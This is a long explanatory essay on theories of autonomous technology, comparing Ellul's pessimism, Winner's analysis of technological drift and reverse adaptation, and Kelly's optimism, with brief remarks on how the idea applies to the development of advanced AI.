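# Autonomous technology: the pessimism of Ellul and Winner, the optimism of Kevin Kelly, and the steering of advanced AI

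## What it means to say that technology is autonomous

Autonomous technology is the idea that technology develops by a logic of its own and that human purposes do not govern it. Langdon Winner, who made the phrase a name for such views in general in *Autonomous Technology* (1977), traced the idea back through Thomas Carlyle and Ralph Waldo Emerson in the nineteenth century. Among more recent adherents he quoted the physicist Werner Heisenberg, who thought that technical civilisation had spread far beyond any human control, and the economist John Kenneth Galbraith, who feared that people were becoming servants of the machine they had built to serve them. Winner admitted that the notion is "patently bizarre" on its surface, and he was puzzled that so many level-headed people had come to believe it.

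### Three authors

Jacques Ellul (1912–1994) taught the history and sociology of institutions in the law faculty of the University of Bordeaux, and also wrote theology as a lay member of the Reformed Church of France. In 1954 he published *La Technique*. By technique he meant all rational methods that aim at efficiency, in every field, so an accounting procedure or an advertising campaign counts as technique as much as a lathe does. The book appeared in English as *The Technological Society* in 1964. According to Elwell's *Technique and Control* (2026), the novelist Aldous Huxley recommended the French original to an American research centre, which then recommended it to the publisher Knopf together with the sociologist Robert K. Merton. Ellul returned to the subject in *The Technological System* and *The Technological Bluff*, published in English in 1980 and 1990.

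Winner, an American political theorist born in 1944, studied at Berkeley in the 1960s. He dates his interest in the subject to December 1964, when a speaker on the steps of Sproul Hall urged students to put their bodies on the gears of the machine and make it stop. After *Autonomous Technology* he wrote the 1980 essay *Do Artifacts have Politics?* and the book *The Whale and the Reactor* (1986). The Society for Social Studies of Science gave him its career award in 2020, according to his university (Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, *Langdon Winner Awarded 2020 John Desmond Bernal Prize*, 2020).

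Kevin Kelly, born in 1952, came to the question from journalism. He left university after one year, spent most of the 1970s photographing remote parts of Asia, edited the *Whole Earth Review* from 1984 to 1990, and was then founding executive editor of the technology magazine *Wired* until 1999. His main books on technology are *Out of Control* (1994), *What Technology Wants* (2010) and *The Inevitable* (2016). He calls the whole interconnected system of tools, ideas and institutions the technium, and he thinks it has acquired some autonomy. Ellul and Winner see a loss of freedom in this, but Kelly welcomes it. The *Biography* on his website attributes his reputation to "radical optimism".

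### Autonomy and the human will

The word autonomy comes from politics and morals. An autonomous person or state governs itself and answers to no outside law. Immanuel Kant considered autonomy the condition of free will. For him, the will is autonomous when it follows moral laws that it gives itself, and heteronomous when outside laws, such as the laws of nature, rule it.

Winner applies these two terms to technology. To call technology autonomous is to say that no external law governs it, and the external law one would expect to govern it is human will. The claim is therefore also about people, since it denies that what they want decides what technology becomes. Ellul made the connection most strongly when he wrote that there can be no human autonomy in the face of technical autonomy. Winner reads him as describing a one-for-one exchange, in which technology gains the independence that people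 lose.

Kant's sense of "autonomous", on which an autonomous thing gives itself its own law, is stronger than the thesis strictly needs. Technology could be out of human control the way the weather is, without governing itself, because markets, rivalries and accidents drive its development. Winner's definition covers this weaker case, since he uses "autonomous technology" as a general label for every view on which technology is somehow out of human control. But he adds that the theories he examines go further and hold that technology now governs its own course, speed and destination.

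### The neutral tool

All these theories reject instrumentalism, the view that technologies are neutral tools and that only their use can be good or bad. Winner divides the everyday version of this view into three beliefs: that people know best what they have made, that they firmly control what they make, and that technology is only a means, whose benefit or harm depends on the user. He calls all three plainly reasonable, but argues that modern conditions have weakened each of them.

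Most people understand almost nothing of the technologies they depend on. This becomes obvious when something breaks and they have to call a specialist, who knows little outside his own field. On control, Winner points to weapons systems, motorways and power networks that appear to expand by their own momentum, and to the unintended effects that follow each wave of innovation. He argues that technology is not neutral because it brings a positive content to the part of life it enters, favouring some ends and crowding out others. The machinery of the industrial age, for example, was clearly not neutral towards the highest ideals of medieval society.

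Winner also objects that debates over good and bad use start too late. By the time a technology is ready to use, its design has already settled many of the interesting questions. He compares this to asking who is at bat long after the baseball game has ended.

These observations weaken instrumentalism more than they establish autonomy. A public that does not understand its power grid can still vote to replace it. A technology may also favour certain ends because the people who paid for it held those ends. Seymour Melman, a critic of the American military economy whom Winner quotes, made this point about weapons: "Men may be captives, but only of other men." In Melman's view, people who say a weapons programme runs itself have stopped looking for the officials who run it.

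Winner grants that such criticisms make a great deal of sense, and he supplies the worst example of the abuse Melman had in mind. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, offered runaway technology in his memoirs as a partial excuse for the crimes of the Nazi regime. Winner calls the excuse intelligible but unjustifiable. He still uses the idea of autonomous technology to explore questions that the usual talk about decision-makers tends to leave out.

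### Four claims that people run together

Someone who says that technology is autonomous may mean any of the following, and often means several at once:

- Technology shapes society.
- Technology follows a fixed course.
- Nobody controls technology.
- Technology has aims of its own.

"Technological determinism" usually means that technology shapes society, that it follows a fixed course, or both, and this ambiguity is one reason arguments about it make little progress. In *Autonomous Technology*, Winner states the strong version of the first claim as two hypotheses. One is that a society's technical base is the fundamental condition affecting all its patterns of life, and the other is that technological change is the single most important source of social change. Few thinkers have accepted both. One who did, the anthropologist Leslie White, pictured a culture as three layers, with technology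 at the bottom, social arrangements in the middle and philosophy on top, each depending on the one below. Critics usually reply that nobody can isolate one cause among climate, religion, markets, population and other factors, and that society also shapes technology, as Japanese traditions have shaped Japan's tools and technical arrangements.

In a weak sense, the claim that technology shapes things is close to trivial, since a tool that determined nothing would be useless. Winner finds a more interesting position, between the trivial and the strong version, in Karl Marx. Marx held that people make their own history but inherit productive equipment they never chose, so each generation makes decisions within arrangements it mostly takes as given. Winner suspects that "determinism" is too strong a word for this.

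In a later essay, Winner describes a cruder position that he calls naive technological determinism, which holds that technology develops solely from an internal dynamic and then moulds society to fit. This combines a claim about where technology comes from with a claim about what it does, and a person could easily accept one and reject the other. Winner contrasts this position with the social determination of technology, the view that the social or economic system around a device matters and the device itself does not.

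To call a given technology inevitable is to claim that somebody will develop it whatever particular people decide. This is narrower than claiming that technology as a whole follows a fixed course, and by itself it doesn't specify when the technology will appear or how it will be designed.

Winner's label "autonomous technology" requires the claim that nobody controls technology. Winner insists that no serious author takes this to mean that people are absent, and that even Ellul, who marks an extreme, has human beings wanting, thinking and deciding at every step of technical progress. Winner compares the situation to a car with somebody at the wheel, where the relation between driver and car is no longer the one people expect. Each person may control a small piece of technology while nobody controls the whole. The publisher of Ellul's *The Technological Society* had this in mind when the book's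 jacket warned of a change that comes "not by design but by drift".

The idea that technology has aims of its own belongs mostly to fiction. In E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops", people in the future live underground and depend for everything on a Machine that, one character complains, develops but not on human lines. Winner treats such stories as symbols. In his reading, the machines' apparent life is human life, which people have put into their devices and then encounter as something foreign. Kelly's title *What Technology Wants* sounds like a literal claim that technology has aims, and his readers have to decide whether a tendency in a system counts as a want.

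The car shows that some of these four claims can be true of a technology while others are false. Suppose a town council votes to build wide roads and move the shops to the edge of town. Twenty years later, nobody there can buy bread without driving. The car has shaped the residents' lives, much as Winner describes when he says that a general wish to move about becomes a specific need for a car. But the council chose this layout, a different vote would have brought a tramline, and cars have no desires.

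Suppose that once light petrol engines existed, somebody was certain to mount one on a carriage. The motor car would then have been inevitable, but it might still have remained a hobby of the rich and changed very little. A government could also have licensed every vehicle, capped the number and kept them out of the cities. People could not, however, have controlled whether the car arrived at all, so a fixed course and a lack of control are more closely related than any other pair on the list.

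Nobody controls a traffic jam. Every driver steers competently, and none of them wants the jam or can end it. But the jam was not inevitable, since a school holiday would have prevented it. It also has no purpose, and by the next morning the town is as it was before.

A hypothetical car with aims of its own might prefer the coast and turn towards the sea whenever the driver let go of the wheel. Its owner could still overrule it or leave it in the garage, and one such car would not reshape the town or determine what engineers build next.

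So evidence against one claim can leave the others untouched. A historian who shows that a society chose between rival designs has refuted the claim that technology follows a fixed course, but has not shown that anyone controls the overall result. Someone who laughs at the idea of machines with wills, as the political theorist George Kateb did, has answered a literal reading of Forster's Machine but not the problem of the traffic jam. Ellul and Winner worry that technology strongly influences society while people have only weak control over it, as if the jam never cleared and the town was slowly rebuilt around it.

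### The technological order and the single machine

Engineers use the word autonomous in a different sense, for machines such as cars, drones or software agents that act for some time without step-by-step instruction. A person sets the task and delegates the steps to the machine. The wish for such machines is ancient. Aristotle remarked that masters would need no slaves if a shuttle could weave by itself, and Winner noted in 1977 that computer programs had begun to make inanimate tools work this way.

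Ellul, Winner and Kelly are talking about technology as a whole, and a technological order can be autonomous in their sense without containing a single autonomous machine. When Ellul published his book in 1954, few machines could do much unaided. A motorway network can keep expanding for decades, beyond what any planner intended, with an attentive human driver in every vehicle. Autonomous machines can also exist within a technological order that stays under political control, such as a fleet of driverless taxis that a city council could ban tomorrow.

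The same distinction between a machine and the order that produces it applies to artificial intelligence, and Winner already noted that the old stories of living machines had moved into debates about that field. Even if every AI system did exactly what its operators asked, such systems could still arrive at a pace that no company or government chose or could control. The machines can also affect the order that produces them, because those that do part of the work of designing further machines leave fewer points at which a person has to decide anything.

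The thesis about the order as a whole raises three questions. The first is whether it is true, and the car example suggests asking this of each claim separately. The second is whether what it describes is good or bad, on which Ellul and Winner disagree with Kelly although they share part of a premise with him. The third is what people can still steer, where steering means changing whether, when, how fast or in what form they develop a technology. An answer to one question does not settle the others. For example, someone who believes that a technology will come whatever anyone decides can still think that a ten-year delay or a different design is worth a great deal of effort.

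## Jacques Ellul, 1954–1988: technique that follows its own logic

Ellul wrote before Winner and Kelly and made the strongest claims of the three. He argued in *The Technological Society* that technique has become a single whole with its own laws, and that people now adapt their purposes to it. Several steps of this argument depend on how broadly he defines "technique".

### What counts as technique

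Ellul points out that every activity has some method, even picking fruit, where a sensible person climbs the tree with little effort and leaves the unripe fruit. He calls this a technical operation, and it is as old as humanity. The modern "technical phenomenon" begins when people consciously examine their methods and compare them by calculation. A swordsmith in Bechuanaland once arrived at a good shape for a blade without calculating, whereas the French ethnologist André Leroi-Gourhan used up-to-date knowledge of weapons to tabulate the efficiency of Zulu swords and arrows. Such comparisons identify the most efficient method, and people start to look for the one best method in fields they used to leave to habit or luck.

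Machines are only a small part of technique in this sense. Ellul counts organisation as technique, whereas the historian Arnold Toynbee believed that the technical age was giving way to an age of organisation, which might cure its ills. An administrator assigns tasks to people so that they reach an agreed objective efficiently, and standardises the work by solving in advance every problem that might interrupt it. The outcome then depends more on instructions than on anyone's talent. Economic planning is also technique, though it involves no machines or manual work, because planners calculate the best means to a stated result. Ellul puts propaganda among the "human techniques", with medicine, teaching methods and vocational guidance, because propagandists apply psychology and sociology to people as an engineer applies mechanics to metal.

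Ellul rejects purely economic definitions of technique. The French economist Jean Fourastié defined technical progress as growth in output from a fixed amount of raw material or labour. Ellul objects that this leaves out surgery and the hydrogen bomb, which have nothing to do with productivity but are among the most highly developed techniques. His own examples include shaving, the Normandy landings and the cremation of thousands of deportees.

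### The automatic choice of methods

Ellul thinks everybody already recognises modern technique as rational and artificial, so he covers these two characteristics briefly. He argues at length for six others: automatism of choice, self-augmentation, unity, the linking of techniques, universality and autonomy.

Automatism means that once people have measured the results of competing methods, they have nothing left to decide. Nobody chooses whether 4 is greater than 3, and in Ellul's view nobody chooses between two methods when one measurably yields more. The person who seems to decide only registers the result, which a machine could do as well. The same thing happens when a technical method competes with a traditional one. Ellul's example is politics, once an art that depended on finesse and sometimes on genius. Lenin turned it into a method with which even a mediocre politician could follow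 a coherent line and avoid catastrophe, using fewer resources than his opponents. People may still practise politics the old way, but they will lose to those who use the technical method.

Ellul reports evidence against his own argument. Firms bought the patents of new machines and never built them, and in 1933 machines already running in England's largest glass factory were bought only to be destroyed. People with a motive other than efficiency had evidently held technique back. He replies that automatism would eventually crush capitalism, which could neither write off its machines fast enough nor distribute everything they made. He took this prediction from Marxist critics and called their criticism accurate. But capitalism adapted, while the Soviet Union, whose supporters promised to give technical progress free play, dissolved in 1991.

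### Who sets the measure of efficiency

The comparison with 4 and 3 works only when both numbers measure the same thing. Suppose one bakery makes 120 loaves an hour with four bakers and another makes 100 with two. The first makes more bread per hour, but the second makes more per baker, 50 loaves against 30. The bakeries could also be ranked by fuel per loaf or by the taste of the bread. Arithmetic can rank them on a given measure, but someone has to choose which measure to use.

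Ellul comes close to admitting this. He mentions industrialists who concentrated their plants as far as possible and then began to break them up again, and others who gave up high output per head for steadier output. In both cases, he says, people found the old method less efficient "from another point of view". This looks like proof that efficiency has several meanings and that people can switch between them, though Ellul treats it as further proof that efficiency decides everything.

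Ellul also confuses a predictable choice with the absence of choice. A thirsty man offered fresh water or sea water will always take the fresh water, but he still chooses it for a reason of his own. Ellul needs the stronger claim that people can no longer act on any other reason.

He gives several replies across the book. One is that society punishes people who apply another measure. When a trade union leader said that productivity was a social scourge in a recession, he was fiercely condemned, because he had put a personal judgment ahead of the rule that people must produce whatever they can.

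Another reply is that when a technique does not suit a human end, the end usually changes. The historian Sigfried Giedion, on whom Ellul relies, studied the mechanisation of baking. Dough is a living substance and did not suit the machines, so manufacturers changed the bread, and mechanisation finally succeeded because the public's taste changed too. Winner later called this kind of adjustment reverse adaptation.

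In his last chapter, Ellul considers technicians who see that the ends have become unclear and try to settle them by measuring human needs. He expects them to keep only what they can calculate and leave the rest "to the sphere of dreams". On his account, the people who supply the methods also decide how to measure the ends.

These replies show strong pressure towards technical measures, but a union leader could still speak out, even though it provoked a storm, and other unions have won shorter hours. Ellul's remarks on competition are more convincing. He says that only propaganda can answer propaganda, and that a group which refuses technical means goes under. If he is right, rivals force technical measures on one another. An army that chose its weapons for their beauty would soon be defeated. The bakery, however, may keep its slower method if enough customers pay for better bread, and could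 do so more easily if all the bakers in town agreed on a rule. How much choice remains therefore depends on how fierce the rivalry is and whether the rivals can make agreements, both of which vary from case to case.

### Self-augmentation and the arithmetic of combination

In Ellul's account, self-augmentation begins with ordinary cooperation. Workers put ideas into the factory's suggestion box. Thousands of teachers refine Maria Montessori's methods without quite noticing how much they have changed them. The steam engine also improved through many small alterations. Eventually the small improvements make a large step easy, and almost any competent person who works on the problem will solve it.

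Ellul's evidence is that the same discovery often occurs in several countries at once. By 1939 atomic research had reached nearly the same point in Germany, Norway, the Soviet Union, the United States and France. Kelly later used simultaneous discovery to support a much more optimistic conclusion. It does show that a discovery rarely depends on one genius. But the atomic researchers read one another's work, and Ellul himself attributes the American lead to the German invasions of Norway and France, the collapse of Germany and the Soviet Union's lack of resources, none of which follows from the logic of physics.

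Ellul acknowledges that "self-augmentation" is an odd name for the joint work of thousands of people, but he defends it by pointing to growth that nobody calculated, wanted or chose. The internal-combustion engine made both the car and the submarine possible. Military staffs devised operational research, the mathematical analysis of decisions, and others soon found that it worked for almost any decision. Techniques also create problems that only further techniques can solve. For example, disposal units, sold to make housework easier, flushed kitchen waste down the sink and polluted rivers. Bacteria needed large amounts of oxygen to break down the waste, so engineers had to work out how to add oxygen to a river.

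Ellul says, without naming a source, that the number of scientists and technicians had doubled every decade for a century and a half. That would multiply the number by more than 32,000. Even if he were right, governments, universities and firms trained and paid these people, so the growth was not obviously automatic.

Ellul condenses this into two laws. The first is that technical progress within a given civilisation is irreversible unless the whole society collapses. He restricts the law to technique as a whole, because any single technique may meet a barrier or fall out of use. He compares technical progress to counting, since one can always add 1 to any number. The comparison shows that there is no last invention, but not that anybody will make the next one.

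The second law is that technical progress tends to grow geometrically, multiplying by the same factor at each step (2, 4, 8, 16) rather than gaining the same amount. Ellul argues that this happens because techniques combine, and a larger stock of them allows more combinations.

Ellul does not calculate how many combinations are possible. With *n* techniques, each can pair with *n* − 1 others, which counts every pair twice, so there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. Ten techniques give 45 pairs and a hundred give 4,950, so ten times as many techniques make 110 times as many pairs. The number of larger combinations grows even faster. Ellul says that modern propaganda arose from four kinds of technique, those of communication, psychology, commerce and authoritarian government, and a hundred techniques contain 3,921,225 different sets of four.

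This calculation does not quite give Ellul's law. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of techniques, so doubling the techniques quadruples the pairs. But the pairs would grow geometrically over time only if the number of techniques grew by a constant percentage each year, which Ellul does not measure.

Most pairs of techniques don't make a useful invention, because the two have nothing to contribute to each other, as with swimming and double-entry bookkeeping. Other pairs work but cost too much, or nobody wants the result. Somebody also has to try them, and a person who tested one pair a week would need 95 years to get through the 4,950 pairs that a hundred techniques allow. Inventors therefore have to select, and they follow money, military orders, curiosity or a hunch. If one pair in a hundred were useful, ten techniques would on average give less than one invention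 and a hundred would give about fifty. But the share may not stay the same. If people find the easy combinations first, it falls, and the number of useful inventions may grow slowly while the number of possible pairs grows quickly.

Given this arithmetic, there are plausibly more opportunities than anyone can survey, and the more possible pairs there are, the more depends on which ones people decide to try.

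### Unity and the linking of techniques

Ellul uses "unity", which his translator rendered as "monism", to mean that all techniques share the same features and are interconnected, so people cannot keep the good ones and drop the bad. His example is the police. Everybody wants them to catch criminals, and to be sure of doing so they must know what everyone is doing. In 1951 the Paris prefect of police described files on anyone whom officers had ever suspected, even where no legal proceedings had followed. Ellul guessed that such a practice would affect half the adult men in the country, an estimate he considered conservative. He attributed this to the improvement of a method that people approved of, not to a wicked government.

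Ellul was right about the temptation, but in 1978 France passed a law on computer files about its citizens and set up a commission to supervise the files. The police still keep files, and must follow rules that do not come from police technique.

Ellul's main argument against the idea that tools are neutral also rests on the unity of technique. He holds that each technique has one technical use, the one that gets the most out of it, and that people can only adopt this use or leave the technique alone. He therefore rejects the argument that a car is neutral because its driver can take a family on holiday or run over a neighbour. Running over a neighbour, he answers, "is not a use; it is a crime". Much of this follows from his definition. If a technique is the best method for a given result, nobody can use it badly and still be using the technique. The definition doesn't settle which results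 people should pursue with it.

Ellul's most ambitious example is atomic research. He held that researchers had to develop the bomb before the nuclear engine, because industrial use required solving all of the bomb's problems and several more. He quotes the French politician Jacques Soustelle, who said of the bomb in 1960, "Since it was possible, it was necessary." Canada and Japan have since run nuclear power stations for decades without building a bomb, so a country can skip that stage. But both benefited from research funded by wartime weapons programmes, and Ellul is probably right that without the war no state would have spent so much on atomic research so early.

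The linking of techniques, in which one technique makes the next one necessary, is the historical side of unity. Ellul starts with the flying shuttle of 1733, which allowed weavers to work faster than spinners could supply them with yarn. James Hargreaves's spinning jenny solved that problem but soon produced more yarn than the weavers could use, so Edmund Cartwright built a mechanical loom. Running many looms together required organisation, and the extra cloth required new commercial methods, credit and transport. Workers crowded into cities, which made town planning necessary. City life became hard to bear, which later made mass entertainment necessary too. In the end only the state could coordinate all this, and it used propaganda to win people's consent.

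The early steps are the most persuasive, since a shortage of yarn is an obvious reason to invent a spinning machine. Even so, about thirty years passed between the shuttle and the jenny. The later steps follow less closely. A crowded city makes people want relief, but films, football, shorter hours and smaller cities would all have provided some. Each problem pushed people to respond, but several different responses would have worked.

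### Universality and autonomy

Ellul described technique as universal both geographically, in that it spreads to every country, and qualitatively, in that it spreads to every part of life. The oil port of Lavera in the south of France illustrates his reasoning about geography. Modern tankers carried more than 30,000 tons, and without a deep channel, special docks and matching reservoirs, French ports had to unload them into small lighters at an extra cost of about three dollars a ton. So the French built a harbour to the same specifications as everybody else. Ellul expected all countries to follow the same path, with France about thirty years behind the United States and China perhaps eighty.

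The spread is real, and Ellul describes its harm well, especially in Africa and Asia, where Western methods broke up communities faster than anyone could replace them. His stronger claim, that technical civilisation cannot coexist with another culture, is hard to test. He concedes that India and Greenland will go on looking different, but says that the differences will be accidental and the essence will be technique, so no surviving custom can count as evidence against his claim.

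Ellul's analysis culminates in the claim that technique is autonomous. Frederick Winslow Taylor, the American engineer who founded scientific management, treated a factory as a closed organism and considered only its efficiency, not what it made or why. Ellul thinks technique as a whole is now closed in the same way to politics, the economy and morality. In his view, a state that intervenes in a technical field for sentimental or theoretical reasons achieves nothing or does harm, and one that intervenes effectively does so through a political technique. He grants that technique is still subject to physical and biological laws, though he adds that people use it to get round them. It is also subject to the clock, because machines that work together have to keep to a timetable.

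Ellul sees human error as the remaining difficulty. He notes that one telephone call in ten was a wrong number. Where engineers cannot remove people, they have to select and train them to fit. He describes the ideal jet pilot as a calm man of about thirty-five who flies the way a good civil servant goes to the office. One test pilot had to give up the job because his wife wept with joy every time he came home, which made him think of accidents.

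The pilot's case, which Ellul admits is extreme, shows how demanding some techniques are, but it is weaker evidence about politics. Ellul argues that the state can act effectively only through technique. This may well be true, because he defines technique so widely that any competent law would count. But a parliament can still use technique to forbid something.

### Technology as a system

By 1977, when the French original of his second book on the subject appeared, Ellul thought "technological society" was an outdated description. Ellul (1980) argues in *The Technological System* that technology has since become a system whose parts are so closely connected that nobody can understand one alone.

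He illustrates the change with two kinds of factory, an example he takes from the French writer Georges Seurat. In the old kind, separate groups of machines stood in separate workshops with stocks of material between them, so a breakdown in one group did not affect the others. In the new kind, a few very large machines form one continuous line with no stocks in between, so a fault anywhere threatens the whole line. The line can run only if information about each stage travels automatically, often to a single control room, which makes the computer unavoidable. Ellul gives more weight to the computer's role in connecting other techniques than to any task it does by itself. People are still needed, because the line depends on someone trained and attentive at the controls, and a strike or an act of sabotage could do immense damage.

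In 1954 Ellul often wrote as if technique were an agent that judged, refused and demanded. Now he insists that the gigantic structure "is not alive in any way", and he calls talk of machines that live and think infantile. He also attacks writers who treat a laboratory experiment as tomorrow's everyday life. Ellul writes that a technology, however autonomous, can develop only in a suitable economic, political and intellectual context and fails without one. This moderates the earlier book, which called technique the prime mover of social, political and economic change. If a context can make a technology fail, then people who can change the context have some control over the technology.

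Ellul's other important addition is the claim that the system as a whole lacks feedback. A thermostat measures how far a room is from the desired temperature and turns the furnace up or down accordingly. Ellul had already discussed self-correcting machines in *The Technological Society*, such as the automatic pilot, which uses a deviation from its course to return to it. According to *Ellul and Technique*, an online summary of his thought, the system cannot yet control its errors or react on its own source, although a capacity of this kind may be emerging. In the kitchen sink example, feedback would mean that dirty rivers led manufacturers to stop selling the disposal units, but in Ellul's account the units stay and engineers go to work on the river.

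DDT is a good test of Ellul's claim that technique is autonomous, and his first book covers the facts up to 1964. The makers announced that the insecticide was harmless to warm-blooded animals. By 1951 researchers had found that it was poisonous in fatty solution and could pass into cows' milk, and from 1956 medical congresses warned of the danger to children. The United States banned nearly all uses in 1972. The ban dealt with the problem at its source, but it took two decades and came through scientists, campaigners and government officials. Ellul could say that this proves his point, because nothing in the system of chemical farming produced the ban, and farmers largely turned to other pesticides. But people outside that system did supply the feedback it lacked, which should be impossible if technique were as autonomous as he had claimed in 1954.

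In *The Technological Bluff*, published in French in 1988, Ellul turned from technique itself to the way people talk about it. The bluff is the public talk that presents each new device as the answer to social and political problems and leaves out its harms. Even when a device works, Ellul argues, its benefits and harms come together, and people who hear only about the benefits rearrange their lives around it without first weighing the two.

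### Why Ellul denied that he was a pessimist

Readers called Ellul a pessimist from the start, and he answered them in the foreword to the 1964 English edition. He says he is not a pessimist by nature or by doctrine, and compares himself to a physician in an epidemic, who may feel the danger himself and still describe the disease accurately. He argues that critics should therefore show that his facts are false or his conclusions unwarranted. In his experience, they instead rejected his description because it conflicted with a conviction they already held, such as "Man has always overcome challenges".

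He also denies that he is a fatalist. His subject is large groups and long trends, where the acts of single persons do not show up, and he does not deny that individuals can act freely. Nor does he believe in a lost age of freedom, since taboos and rites determined people in earlier societies too. What he offers is the most probable development, which will follow if everyone thinks only of adapting and succeeding. He names three things that could prove him wrong:

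- A general war might destroy so much that no technological society remained.
- Enough people might understand the threat to their personal and spiritual life and decide to assert their freedom by changing the course of events.
- God might intervene and change the direction of history or human nature.

Ellul means the third condition seriously. His translator, John Wilkinson, explains that for Ellul a Christian's task is to testify to the truth about this world and the next, not to draw up programmes of social action. Ellul concedes that sociology can take none of the three conditions into account. He offers no solution and thinks it would be dishonest to invent one. But he thinks that freedom consists in overcoming necessity, and that the first free act is to recognise that necessity. He means the book as "a call to the sleeper to awake".

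The New Atlantis' *Confronting the Technological Society* accepts this defence and calls it unjust and superficial to describe Ellul as a doomsayer, given his other writings and his religious commitments. That is a fair judgement of Ellul, but the book is harder to defend, because its main text does not read like a statement of probabilities and would give a reader who believed it no reason to wake up. Ellul says that no power on earth can withstand the pressure of technique and that it is too late to set limits to it. He begins the last chapter by stating that it is "vanity to pretend it can be checked or guided".

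The second condition is the only one people could bring about on purpose, and Ellul's own account makes it improbable, because few people will see the threat if propaganda and entertainment keep them content. Later he thought that even seeing it would not be enough. The American writer Charles Reich predicted in *The Greening of America* (1970) that a new consciousness would give people mastery over technology, and Ellul ridiculed this as control by magic wand. He considered awareness the first step, and admitted in 1964 that he did not know what the second was.

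## Langdon Winner, 1977–1986: how people lose control of systems they built

Winner took the word "autonomous" from Ellul but used it more cautiously. In *Autonomous Technology* he treats the idea as a clue and asks what people had noticed when they reported that technology was out of control. Some describe scientific technology transforming the whole world. Others mean large technical systems that seem to grow by themselves, or a person lost among machinery he needs to live.

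Such reports make sense only where people expect to be in control. Winner points out that some peoples have lived well believing that nature would provide for them. Western writers have usually pictured the user of a tool as master and the tool as slave. The English philosopher Francis Bacon (1561–1626) considered conquering nature a nobler ambition than conquering countries. When technology does something its supposed masters did not order, they are baffled, and Winner thinks "autonomous technology" is often a name for this bafflement.

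Ellul wrote that technique tolerates no judgment from outside and creates its own morality, and he seems to have meant this almost literally. Winner compares such sentences to the word "soul" as a sceptic understands it, a convenient term for whatever people cannot yet explain about human life. He wants to replace the mystery with ordinary mechanisms in which somebody is still in control.

### The snowmobile in Sevettijärvi

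Winner takes his best example from Pertti Pelto's study of the Skolt Lapps (now usually called the Skolt Sámi) in the Sevettijärvi region of Finland. They lived by herding reindeer and travelled by sled and on skis. In the 1960s a schoolteacher brought a snowmobile to the district for fishing trips. The Skolts saw how it could help their own work and deliberately adopted it, because it let them complete the annual roundup in a single operation.

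Herders no longer had to stay close to the animals through the winter, so they gave up winter herding. Tame reindeer went wild, and after that only organised groups of snowmobiles could bring them in. The herds became less fertile and shrank sharply, possibly because the motorised roundups stampeded pregnant females. Many families sold animals to buy and maintain the snowmobiles, and eventually left herding.

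According to Winner, a society of near equals came to have winners and losers almost overnight. People who mastered the machine and the money economy could afford washing machines, telephones, chain saws and household gas, which they came to regard as needs. Those who knew the old way of herding best had to swallow their pride and work for wages, or be unemployed, which nobody in the traditional culture had ever been.

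The Skolts wanted faster herding and got it, but none of them chose wild herds or a divided community. Pelto concluded that neither the machine nor the culture could explain the outcome alone. The snowmobile changed work and households very widely, but individual differences affected how each person coped. Winner uses the case to distinguish choosing from adapting. The family that bought the first snowmobile made a choice, while a family that bought one after its neighbours' machines had scattered the herds was adapting, because it could no longer collect its own animals on skis.

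Winner does not ask what the Skolts could have done instead, although the answer matters for his thesis. One family could not have kept its reindeer tame while everyone else herded by snowmobile. The community might have continued winter herding and used snowmobiles only for transport, but it would have had to foresee the consequences early and make a rule that every household obeyed. The loss of control therefore came as much from households deciding separately as from the snowmobile itself.

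### Technological drift

Winner calls this kind of change technological drift. People adopt many innovations, each for narrow reasons, and the innovations interact in ways nobody anticipated. He builds on the economist Robert Heilbroner, who thought technological determinism was a problem of one period in history, in which people have released the forces of technical change but have only rudimentary means of guiding them. If Heilbroner was right, people could end the problem by building institutions to guide technical change, which would not be possible if determinism were a law of history.

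Some of the uncertainty is permanent. The Athenian statesman Solon warned in a poem that nobody can tell how an action will turn out, and the philosopher Hannah Arendt argued that each deed sets off others without end. Winner accepts this, but he thinks people use it to excuse too much. For instance, anyone could have predicted that cities would get louder, and someone could have set limits before the noise became dangerous to health. Television had influenced children for almost thirty years before social scientists treated its effects on them as a serious research question.

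Winner explains why nobody looked for unintended consequences by saying that they are "not not intended". The original plan usually contains nothing to prevent them, because people want a new technology to do more than its stated purpose. Charles Babbage did not foresee what others would do with calculating machines, and few people would want computers confined to the uses he had in mind. Winner concludes that technology is most productive when nobody foresees or controls the full range of its results. He describes this as a voluntary determinism, in which people hope for pleasant surprises, put up with the nasty ones and call the total progress.

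Drift also undermines a common theory of democracy, in which citizens notice a threat to their interests, organise and bargain with other groups. They may notice the threat from a new technology only after it has harmed them, when they can do little except ask for compensation. Winner calls this politics "barndoor closure", since the horses have already left. Harvey Brooks, Herbert Simon and other scholars wanted the government to study technologies in advance and encourage more people to help assess them. Winner doubted that more data would help while reformers kept promising not to restrain technology. The United States Congress created an Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 but stopped funding it in 1995, which supports his suspicion that the obstacle is a lack of will as well as knowledge.

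### The technological imperative

With enough foresight, people might avoid many of the results of drift, but they would still have to supply the conditions that a technology needs in order to work. Winner calls the pressure to do so the technological imperative. A car, for example, needs factories, repair shops, fuel and roads. Some of the conditions are technical and others are economic, because a technique can make something scarce that nobody had thought of as a resource. Donor hearts became scarce only when surgeons learned to transplant them.

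Ellul had described much of this as the linking of techniques. Winner makes explicit that anyone who chooses a means to a result must also provide everything the means requires. He adds that people sometimes meet the requirements before they have the technology. The economic historian Walt Rostow, for example, listed what a traditional society had to change to modernise, including replacing warm family ties, to a degree, with impersonal judgments of how well people do their jobs. Governments that followed such advice rearranged their societies for industries that did not yet exist there.

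The necessity holds only for people who want the result and keep to the chosen means. Winner compares having a technology to having a child. A parent who must buy food and shoes has not lost control of his life to an outside power. But Winner argues that people forget this condition when their survival depends on the technology. They treat the requirement as a moral standard and regard anyone who questions it as malicious, stupid or mad. For example, he says that once people rely on electricity for the basic activities of life, they must build as many power plants as they need.

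Events after 1973 suggest that this need was more flexible than it looked. American demand for electricity had grown by about seven per cent a year for decades. When prices rose, customers bought more efficient appliances and industry changed its methods. Demand then grew much more slowly, and utilities cancelled more than a hundred planned nuclear reactors. Winner was right that the country had to have electricity, but this imperative did not determine how much people needed or which kind of plant would supply it.

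### Reverse adaptation

Winner believes that people now rarely use technology as they would an ordinary tool, by starting with an end, choosing a means, using it, and judging the result against the end. Hardly anyone follows a large system from its conception to its products. Most people encounter it only as customers, and he calls what they do "utilization" rather than use because they have no say in the system's purpose or design. Others work inside it and care mainly that it runs well. In these circumstances, people begin to adjust their ends to the available means, and his term for this is reverse adaptation.

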